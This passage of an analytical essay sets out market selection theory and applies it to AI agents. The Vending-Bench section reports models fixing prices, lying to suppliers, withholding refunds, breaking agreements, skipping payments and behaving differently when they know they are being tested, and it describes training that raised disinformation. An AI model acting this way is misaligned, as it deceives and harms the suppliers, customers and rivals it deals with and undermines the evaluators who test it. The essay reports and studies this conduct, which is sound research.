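If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. The more sharply φ curves, the more weight the investor gives to bad distributions, and in the extreme case the investor considers only the worst one.

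Lecture notes by Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, set out the key step. The investor acts like someone with ordinary preferences but altered beliefs and altered patience. She weights each distribution by μ_n φ′(y_n), where φ′ is the slope of φ, so the gloomier ones count for more. Her discount factor is multiplied by

[ Σ μ_n φ′(y_n) ] / φ′( φ⁻¹( Σ μ_n φ(y_n) ) ).

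An investor who dislikes ambiguity might face two equally likely distributions. Under the first, bad years are 60% likely and her expected utility is 1.8. Under the second, bad years are 40% likely and her expected utility is 2.2. If φ is the logarithm, she gives the first distribution a weight of 55% and so acts as if bad years were 51% likely instead of 50%. This lowers her survival index by 0.0002, but her discount factor rises by half a percent, which adds 0.0050. She saves so much more that her wealth grows relative to that of an investor with correct beliefs and no dislike of ambiguity.

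A different φ, −exp(−y/2), distorts the investor's beliefs by the same amount but leaves her discount factor unchanged, and her share of wealth slowly shrinks. The logarithmic investor's aversion to ambiguity, by contrast, grows as she becomes poorer, so she saves hardest when she is close to ruin.

Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) published the full theorem under the same title. With persistent ambiguity and aggregate risk, an investor survives if her aversion decreases quickly enough, and she even drives out equally patient expected-utility investors with correct beliefs. The requirement is

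−φ‴/φ″ ≥ −2φ″/φ′.

Investors whose aversion to ambiguity stays constant or increases survive only if there is no aggregate risk. If investors can learn the true distribution over time, the ambiguity disappears and all investors with correct beliefs survive.

The requirement is strict. In the common family where ambiguity aversion equals k/y, it reduces to k + 1 ≥ 2k, so k can be at most 1, which is the logarithmic case. The guarantee doesn't cover investors with stronger aversion, including the worst-case investor, for whom k is infinite. It therefore covers only mildly cautious investors, who survive because they spend less today.

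### Waiting for the disaster

Long-run theorems are a poor guide to what happens over a few decades. In *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, Li (2022) simulated an economy with two investors and occasional disasters, using figures based on US data. In bad times, the true rate of disasters is 0.12 a year. One investor knows that rate and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other is robust and plans for a rate of 0.15, which rises to 0.20 for three years after a disaster. They can trade only stocks and a safe bond, and the chosen history has three disasters in a century.

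The robust investor holds fewer stocks. His relative wealth declines gradually in normal times and jumps when a disaster hits, because the other investor loses more when share prices fall. In a version of the model with disaster insurance, he buys protection that pays out less often than he expects, and the premiums reduce his wealth between disasters.

An outsider would struggle to tell which of the two investors is right. Li calculates that a statistical test to distinguish a disaster rate of 0.12 from one of 0.20 would be wrong about 15% of the time, even with 100 years of data. Someone who compared the investors over thirty calm years would conclude that caution loses, but could conclude the opposite just after a crash.

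The simulation has a finite horizon, so it can't show who survives in the end. But both investors have logarithmic preferences, and Li proves in a separate chapter that market selection works for such investors even in incomplete markets. This suggests that the robust investor's recoveries only interrupt a long decline.

### Regret decides who survives

The investors described so far have fixed beliefs or a fixed set of them, but real investors learn. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) asked which kinds of learners survive. They compared Bayesian learners, who start with a list of possible models, with no-regret learners, whose methods come with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. No-regret learners are robust because they don't rely on any model being true, rather than because they assume the worst, as Condie's investor does.

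Regret here is how far an investor's log wealth falls short of what the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Both investors face the same prices and the same hindsight portfolio, so those terms cancel. After T rounds,

log(wealth of n / wealth of m) = regret of m − regret of n + a constant for their starting wealth.

This identity is exact at every T. It leads to their main theorem, that an investor survives if and only if her regret stays within a constant of every rival's. An investor whose regret exceeds a rival's by 3 has about a twentieth of that rival's wealth, and if the gap grows without bound, she goes extinct.

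Computer scientists usually regard a learner as successful if its average regret per round falls to zero. That isn't enough to survive in a market. If two learners both have regret proportional to log T after T rounds, the one with the larger multiplier still sees its share of wealth fall to zero.

| Investor | Regret after T rounds | Wealth relative to an investor who knows the true probabilities |
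|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the truth on a finite list | Constant | Stays above a fixed fraction |
| No-regret learner with one unknown probability | About ½ log T | Falls like 1/√T |
| Bayesian with the truth missing from the list | Proportional to T | Falls exponentially |

The result in the first row follows because a Bayesian investor's wealth is the same as if she had divided her starting money among the models on her list and invested each part separately according to its model. If the list has ten equally likely models and one is true, the part invested according to that model alone gives her at least a tenth of what a fully informed investor with the same starting money would have. Her regret therefore never exceeds the informed investor's by more than log 10, or about 2.3.

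Because the no-regret learner has no finite list of possible probabilities, its wealth keeps falling further behind that of any Bayesian whose finite list contains the true one, though more and more slowly. Easley and colleagues note that one standard no-regret method is the same as Bayesian learning with every possible probability on the list. On the 60% coin, such a learner typically has about 2% of the informed investor's wealth after 10,000 rounds and 0.2% after a million.

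If a Bayesian investor's prior excludes the true model, the investor becomes certain of the closest wrong one and falls behind an investor who knows the true odds by a fixed average amount of log wealth each round. That amount is 0.0051 for a Bayesian who has settled on a 55% chance of heads when the true chance is 60%. A no-regret learner who starts with equal wealth and no information about the coin typically catches up with this Bayesian after about 500 rounds and is about a thousand times richer after 2,000.

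Small errors take longer to drive the Bayesian out of the market. If her closest model is wrong by ε, she can lose as little as 2ε² a round, so halving the error makes her last about four times as long against a rival with constant regret. Easley and colleagues put her survival time at no more than the order of 1/ε² rounds against such a rival, 1/ε³ against a learner with logarithmic regret and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like √T. For an error of one percentage point, the bound for logarithmic regret allows about a million rounds, but solving their equation, log T = 2ε²T, gives about 55,000.

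The simulation shows the same early advantage. The true chance was 70%, but the closest value among the Bayesian's models was 80%. During the first 10,000 steps, the Bayesian held more than half the wealth about half the time. In the second half of a million-step run, the no-regret learner held nearly all the wealth almost all the time.

A Bayesian with a correct list can still be ruined by mistakes in updating. Easley and colleagues considered one who slightly overweights or underweights new evidence at random, with errors that average zero. The errors don't cancel, because they multiply. Weighting old evidence by 1.01 and then by 0.99 leaves 0.9999 of its weight, so she slowly forgets what she has learned and never becomes certain. They prove that she is eventually ruined against any learner who converges to the truth, but this may take a very long time. With 1% errors, evidence takes about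 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight.

### Hedging between ways of learning

Certainty is also a handicap when the world changes. A Bayesian considers two models of a coin, one with a 75% chance of heads and one with a 25% chance. The coin follows the first model for 2,000 rounds and then switches to the second. She needs about 2,000 more rounds to change her mind, and she loses about 0.55 of log wealth in most of them.

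Easley and colleagues fix this with a small change to Bayes' rule. After each update, the investor adds 1/t² to every model's weight, where t is the number of rounds so far, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This keeps any model's weight from becoming vanishingly small. In the coin example, recovery takes roughly 30 rounds instead of 2,000. If nothing changes, her regret stays constant with high probability, because the added weights shrink quickly enough. If the world switches among models on the list a fixed number of times, her regret grows only like log T. The method doesn't help if the world switches to a model that isn't on the list.

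A second hybrid is designed for that problem. The investor follows the Bayesian strategy while running a no-regret method in the background on the same data, and switches permanently to the no-regret method if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind. If the truth is on the list, the chance of switching by mistake within T rounds is at most 1/T, and expected regret stays constant. If the truth isn't on the list, regret still grows no faster than about √T.

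That second guarantee is weak by the standard of their own survival theorem, because the threshold for switching has to be high to prevent false alarms. Suppose a Bayesian has settled on 55% when the truth is 60%. If she has three models on her list, at least 30% of her money on each outcome and a horizon of 10 million rounds, their formula doesn't trigger the switch until about round 5.4 million. By then a no-regret rival would own practically the whole market.

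The proof about the Bayesian's wealth suggests a simpler hedge. An investor can put half her money in the Bayesian strategy and half in the no-regret one, and never move money between them. She then has at least half the wealth she would have had by putting everything in the better one, so her regret exceeds the lower of the two strategies' regrets by at most log 2, or about 0.69. She therefore survives whenever either strategy would survive on its own.

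The same method works for the gamblers. Someone who can't decide between staking 10% and staking 20% can split their money equally between two accounts, use one stake in each, and finish with at least half of what the better stake would have produced alone. In a compounding market, being unsure how cautious to be at most halves an investor's final wealth, provided that the money is divisible and losses in one account can't spill over into the other.

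### From investors to firms and software

Easley and colleagues say that their result depends on agents repeatedly putting resources at risk, with the outcomes determining how much they can risk next time, and not on the particular securities in the model. Where payoffs add up rather than compound, as in many auctions and online shops, a slower learner earns less each period but doesn't disappear.

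A relief contractor with a fixed fleet is in that position. If it delivers 94 loads a day while its rival delivers 100, it can continue as long as it covers its costs. Contractors that buy trucks with their profits are closer to investors, and their profit margins matter a great deal. Suppose both contractors are paid per load and have running costs equal to the payment for 90 loads a day. The cautious contractor's daily profit is then the payment for 4 loads, while its rival's is the payment for 10. If the rival's fleet grows by 5% a year, the cautious contractor's grows by 2%, and its size relative to the rival's halves every 24 years. With no running costs, the same 6% price of robustness would take about 240 years to halve its relative size.

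Firms also raise money from outside, which weakens the link between past results and future size. Friedman allowed for outside funding but expected it only to delay a business's failure. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time. Other firms have some chance of lasting forever and can still attract investors, so after a long time practically none of the surviving firms maximize profits. Limited liability also complicates the comparison, since creditors may bear part of a firm's worst losses.

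The theorems that say markets eliminate cautious investors also assume that a rival already has the right model, or has it among a few candidates, and that the world stays the same long enough for this to matter. Such a rival is plausible in a long-established insurance market but much less so in a new industry. If every firm's model is wrong, the firm with the least wrong model wins, and that may be the cautious firm.

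None of this applies to investors who hold back to avoid doing harm. An investor who refuses to own a profitable but harmful business bets as if it will do badly, so if it does well, she falls behind like any other investor with inaccurate beliefs. Her refusal may never pay off financially, whereas a worst-case investor recovers when the disaster comes. She can still keep her market share by saving more. In the ticket example, saving an extra half a percentage point was enough to offset a five-point error.

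Trading programs that reinvest their profits fit the theory closely. A program that bids for advertising space or sets prices in a shop fits it only if the owner bases the program's next budget on its recent results. Owners can also replace a program's strategy with a competitor's. Blume and Easley leave imitation out of their models, arguing that people in developed financial markets learn from each other much more slowly than they trade. Where imitation is faster, owners will often copy a strategy that is ahead by luck. After 100 rounds on the 60% coin, the gambler who stakes 10% is still ahead of the one who stakes 20% about three times in ten, and it takes about 1,000 rounds for this to drop to one time in twenty.

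## AI agents competing in simulated markets

Market selection theorems describe a trader by its beliefs, patience and attitude to risk. A program that runs a shop also has to bargain, judge which suppliers to trust and decide whether to keep its promises. An owner who chooses between such programs by profit may never find out how each program made its money. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has measured both profits and conduct by having models run simulated vending machines.

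### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

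Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one thing and then try to sell another. Honest suppliers also bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Under the instructions, only the model's year-end bank balance counts, and some of the 2026 runs added an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize it.

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade stock and make agreements, but each is scored separately.

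In both versions, selection happens outside the game, when an owner uses the scores to choose a model. Every game starts again from $500, and a single machine can sell only so much, which limits how far early profits compound. Neither version is therefore a market in the sense of the previous section.

The scores also vary a great deal. In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), two models turned a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

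### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead with an average of just over $8,000 in five solo runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had made just under $5,500. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. Inc. adds that the model lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

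Opus 4.6 was ruthless, but it was also harder to cheat than some of the models it beat, so its success is not clear evidence that ruthlessness helps. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can.

The next generation of models gave a different result. Playing alone, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 $7,524, but GPT-5.5 made more money when the two met in the Arena. Opus 4.7 invented price quotes to use against its suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5's only misconduct in Andon Labs' tests was taking part in some price cartels.

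Opus 4.8 followed in May. The subtitle of Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", suggests that good conduct cost the model money. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus models when playing alone, and lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

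The causes Andon Labs lists have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership", close to what a good model earns in a year. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine nearly empty, and it kept charging more than its rivals for a Coke after people had stopped buying.

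Being cheated was a failure of robustness, because Opus 4.8 acted as if its best guess about a supplier were true and had no protection when the guess was wrong. Its refusal to cheat was restraint, which would have cost it some money even if every supplier had been honest. Of the faults listed, only the weak bargaining could be even partly due to restraint, since a model that won't invent quotes gives up a bargaining tool.

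A second test supports this reading. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 again with its reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max", and it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At "Max", the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to compress its record of earlier events into a summary more than twice as often. If honesty were the main cause of the low score, there would be no obvious reason for the score to rise when the model reasoned less.

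Some of the earlier behavior returned in June with Anthropic's Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 finished last. Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

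### Why staying out of a cartel can pay

Refusing to fix prices may be more profitable in this game than fixing them. Andon Labs notes that customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option. Suppose three machines sell cans that cost $1 each, and 60 customers a day go to whichever machine is cheapest, splitting evenly if prices are equal.

| Prices | Daily profit of each cartel member | Daily profit of the third machine |
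|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.00 | no cartel | $20 |
| All three agree on $2.50 and keep to it | $30 | $30 |
| Two agree on $2.50, the third charges $2.40 | $0 | $84 |

A cartel that doesn't include every seller loses customers to those who stay out. Refusing to join therefore costs a machine $10 a day only if all three would have kept to the agreement. This may be partly why GPT-5.5 lost nothing by turning down Fable 5's offer. It also makes a refusal hard to interpret, because an agent that cares only about money might also refuse, or accept and then undercut the others.

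### Broken agreements and a new record

Opus 5 accepted agreements and then undercut its competitors. TechFeed reports that when Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the Arena, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5's $11,182 is often quoted as a record, which it was for a time, but it is the model's average when playing alone.

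One of the eleven was a deal with Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned it and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both rivals kept undercutting Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also set up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored complaints that deserved a refund, though it didn't promise refunds and then withhold them, as Opus 4.6 had.

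Even Opus 5's solo record beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, which is smaller than either model's margin on the leaderboard (±$2,094 for Opus 5 and ±$1,181 for Opus 4.7). GPT-6 Astra then took first place by a wide lead, with $15,515.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three more models, tested in September. GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. None of them colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

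All three lied to suppliers, however. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 had become more restrained about cartels but was still dishonest with suppliers, so a model can show restraint in one area and not in another.

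### Does lying raise the score?

A lie can win a better price. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the false figure. At 20 sodas a day, saving 35 cents each would add about $2,600 over a year, more than a quarter of the model's $9,235 average.

That advantage is hard to find in the overall scores.

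| Model | Average solo balance | Seen lying to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The three honest models average about $10,900 and the six others about $10,700. Opus 4.8 would lower the first figure if it were in the table. All three honest models come from OpenAI, so the comparison may reflect differences between developers more than the effect of lying.

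The models differ in skill as well as conduct, so comparing one model with another can't separate the effects of the two. GPT-6 Sol lied and made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra made still more without lying. A better test would run the same model through the same simulated year many times, with and without an instruction never to lie. The table does show that an honest model can reach the top. Andon Labs attributes the best models' success to steady work throughout the year and to finding good prices, through persistent negotiation or better suppliers.

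### Too much suspicion

A model can also protect itself too much. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the solo game in November. The model knew it was being tested and recalled the paper about the test. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed only small orders, so it never qualified for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

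The model was partly right to be suspicious, since the benchmark does contain dishonest suppliers, but it responded to them badly. Suppose a model needs 1,000 cans to sell at $2 each. A new supplier charges $1.00 a can for bulk orders and $1.40 for small ones, always paid in advance. If the supplier is fraudulent, it delivers nothing.

| Plan | Profit if the supplier is honest | Profit if the supplier is a fraud |
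|---|---|---|
| One bulk order | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| A trial order of 100, then bulk | $960 | −$140 |
| Orders of 100 only | $600 | −$140 |

The price of robustness is 4% for the trial order and 40% for the model that keeps ordering in hundreds. Both plans have the same worst case, so the extra 36 percentage points add no protection. Choosing well among equally safe plans avoids this waste. Opus 4.8, with its $9,000 membership, behaved more like the first row of the table, and Fable 5.2 more like the last.

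Even with the trial order, the model could lose $840 if the supplier fills that order honestly and then disappears with the bulk payment. Splitting the remaining 900 cans into a few medium-sized orders would limit that loss but forfeit some discounts.

### Small samples and players who know it is a game

Andon Labs bases most of these results on five or six solo runs and four to six Arena games. If three equally good models played four games, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three. GPT-6 Sol's lead in the Arena is more believable because the model also finished well ahead of the other two in solo runs.

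The evidence on conduct is also limited in places. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs found that, even after allowing for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

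Many of the models realized that nothing they did would affect real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 once turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that it usually refused out of fear of consequences more than ethics. A model that refuses for this reason may stop refusing when it no longer expects a penalty. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it refused because integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

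Knowing that it is being tested can also improve a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two models took a forbidden shortcut in a task built to tempt them. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

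A simulation could make a model look better or worse than it would be in a real shop. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs reported the eleven broken agreements. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't accept that breaking them was harmless because the model knew it was in a simulation. According to TechFeed's summary of his argument, people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can.

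Tests with real businesses would settle whether conservative agents lose out to aggressive ones, but so far they have mostly tested competence. An earlier Claude model that ran a kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and lost its money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own companies and compete for profit in the real economy. By early December 2026, the fifteen businesses on display had made twelve sales between them, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The company with the smallest loss had sold nothing, so at this stage its result shows only that it had spent little.

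### Customers who can't check

The Arena's customers see each machine's price before they buy, so a model can't win them over by lying about it. Andon Labs found models lying instead to suppliers, rivals, and customers who had already paid and wanted a refund. *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2026 ICML paper by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, studies what happens when customers must choose based only on what sellers tell them.

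El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played an audience of twenty people with different backgrounds. Each person read competing messages, gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred.

El and Zou then trained the models on the results using two methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the winning messages. The second method also trains it to predict what the audience thought of each message, so that it learns why one did better. Neither method directly rewards false statements, and El and Zou prompted the models to be truthful and stick to the information provided.

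| Task | Gain with the audience | Accompanying change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The percentage rise in the last row doesn't show how common disinformation became. Going from 1 post in 100 to about 3 in 100 would be a rise of that size. Language models served as both the audience and the judge of what counted as deceptive, and real shoppers or voters might respond differently. The gains also don't measure how much is lost by being honest, since training can make a message clearer or livelier without making it less true. A seller who made all the honest improvements and left out the false claims would probably keep part of the 6.3%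 gain.

A short calculation shows how training on approval can spread false claims that nobody asked for. Suppose a fraction d of a model's pitches contain one, and that such a pitch beats an honest one with probability w. If the pitches compete in random pairs and the model learns to imitate the winners, the new fraction is

d² + 2w d(1 − d).

With d = 10% and w = 60%, it rises to 11.8% after one round and 43% after ten. The company running the training sees only that its pitches are selling better. Approval is a proxy for what the customer wants from the product, and the training makes the two diverge, much as hard optimization did with the proxies in the section on cautious objectives.

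Suppose customers spot a fraction c of the false claims and choose the honest pitch whenever they do. The false pitch then wins with probability w(1 − c), where w is its win rate when nobody notices, and honest pitches spread once this falls below one half. At w = 60%, customers need to catch only one false claim in six. At w = 90%, they need to catch 44%. Customers therefore have to check much more thoroughly when the lie is very persuasive than when it is a minor exaggeration.

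Customers who find out after paying can still change the result by getting refunds. When w is 60%, the dishonest seller makes 60 sales for every 40 by the honest one, and it loses this lead once more than a third of its buyers get a refund. This only works if the seller grants refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them, while Opus 4.7 refused them all. The company would also have to train its models on sales after refunds, because a model trained on the audience's first reaction would keep learning to exaggerate, however many buyers later returned the product.

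## Whether AI developers who pay for caution lose ground

A company that trained its sales model on purchases net of refunds would wait weeks for each batch of results and win fewer customers at first. The delay and the lost customers are part of the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. Unlike the price of robustness, the tax includes time and money that the developer spends before the system makes any decisions.

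According to the EA Forum, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping a group to pay together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align.

How much a given tax disadvantages a developer depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates performance (how well a system does its tasks), cost (how much it takes to build and run) and date (how soon it is ready). If the first AI to pass some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains control of everything, a rival system that takes 100 days longer to build loses, even if it is twice as capable at half the cost. In an economy that AI agents take over gradually, a 100-day delay hardly matters,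 but a model that costs 20% more to run may lose customers year after year.

Kokotajlo considers the impact penalties described earlier cheap and fairly quick to add, and thinks agents that have them could compete in a gradually changing economy. But a government in a struggle for power would have little use for an adviser that avoids large effects.

Kokotajlo worries that in such an economy at least one unaligned AI will cut ethical corners that aligned ones won't. This may give it only a small advantage, which would decide the outcome only if competition on cost and performance were extremely intense. The advantage also takes time to have an effect. But aligning a system takes time too, so he suggests hoping for moderate date competition, which would leave enough time for the safety work but not enough for every small advantage to matter.

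### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which teams compete only to finish first. In the two-team version, each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the higher c − s finishes first. Its system then works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, each team considers a safe win by its rival as bad as a disaster.

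Suppose both teams know that A is ahead by Δ = 0.2. If B chooses safety s_B, A can choose anything up to s_B + Δ and still finish first. B gains by cutting its own safety to overtake A as long as

s_B > (1 − e)(s_B + Δ).

The left side is B's payoff from winning and the right side is its payoff from letting A win. The two are equal at s_B = Δ(1 − e)/e, which gives A a safety level of Δ/e.

| Enmity, e | B's safety level | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
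|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

The more capable team wins in every row, but at high enmity it has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead.

Knowing more about the rival makes disaster more likely. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e = 1. If both teams can see both capabilities, the lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance is 50%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the same pattern more generally.

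The model has one prize, and each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. It also leaves out the main protection cautious investors have in a market, which is that a crash hurts reckless investors more. In this race a disaster destroys both teams, so the careful team can never profit from the other's mistake.

Concern about safety can also be a reason to keep racing. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the example of a developer who expects about an 80% chance that AI turns out well if that developer builds it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by about 20 percentage points. This conclusion depends entirely on the developer's belief that it would do better than its competitors, and every competitor may believe the same about itself.

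### When the values themselves are a handicap

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, whether good values would lose out even if aligning AI carried no competitive disadvantage. Part of the disadvantage comes from how hard it is to give an AI any chosen goal, and research might remove that part. Another part comes from the goal itself. Better training can't remove this part, because an AI that has a rule against lying has fewer strategies available than one without it.

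The main reply is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, under which agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals and use the resources they gain for different ends. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can gather resources in exactly the same way as the AI, and they differ only in what they eventually build. If the assumption holds, each should keep roughly the share of resources it started with.

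Some values make it harder for an agent to copy a competitor's strategy. A risk-averse agent turns down gambles like the 50% stakes in the section on markets, which raise average wealth but almost always end in ruin. It therefore has less influence on average than an agent that accepts them, even though it nearly always ends up richer.

Uncertainty about values is a clearer handicap. Agents who haven't worked out what they want need to keep their options open and take time to think, while a rival with a simple goal can commit at once. One comment on Carlsmith's talk mentions a race to launch space probes, which would penalize anyone who stopped to reflect.

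Carlsmith's hardest case is agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible, which he compares to locusts. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and they would have no reason to sign an agreement against waste. A paperclip maximizer would sign one and wouldn't burn the galaxy, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips.

The effect of a 1% advantage depends on whether it compounds. If two groups expand in separate directions, one that travels 1% faster fills about 3% more space. If their resources grow exponentially from an equal start and one group's growth rate is 1% higher, that group has 41% more after the other has doubled 50 times, and twice as much after 100 doublings. The commenter on the talk sees about an 80% chance that defence will beat attack in space, and so puts the expected loss from ignoring the locusts at roughly 20%. Carlsmith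 is more inclined to restrain them, though he worries about how much central control this could require.

These arguments concern the far future, for which there is no data. For companies selling AI today, the strategy-stealing assumption implies only that a careful developer can copy almost everything a careless one does except skipping precautions, so its disadvantage is the burden of those precautions.

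### What safeguards cost

Developers could gain ground through safety work if it also makes a better product. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI used people's ratings of GPT-3's answers to train it to follow instructions. The raters preferred a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but mixing in some of the original training data recovered most of the loss.

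Customers want a model that does what they ask, so they will pay for that part of alignment. They have less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help someone else build a weapon. A single round of training often includes both, and it can improve the product overall even if the refusals alone make it worse. Even then, the training has an opportunity cost if the same money would have bought a larger improvement elsewhere.

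Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help, are among the best-measured safeguards. In tests the company published in January 2025, separate classifier models checked the main model's inputs and outputs. They cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, a difference that could be due to chance in that sample.

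A year later the company had a version that added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A probe that takes little computation now screens every conversation by reading the main model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious ones to a full classifier. If a full check takes 24% as much computation as running the model, and the probe sends on one conversation in twenty, the full checks add 1.2% on average.

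If an AI company spends half its revenue on running its models, a 24% overhead would use up another 12% of revenue, and a 1% overhead would use up another 0.5%. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026. The first version of the filters could have eliminated a margin of that size, while the second would reduce it only slightly. This drop in overhead, which took about a year, is an example of Christiano's second response.

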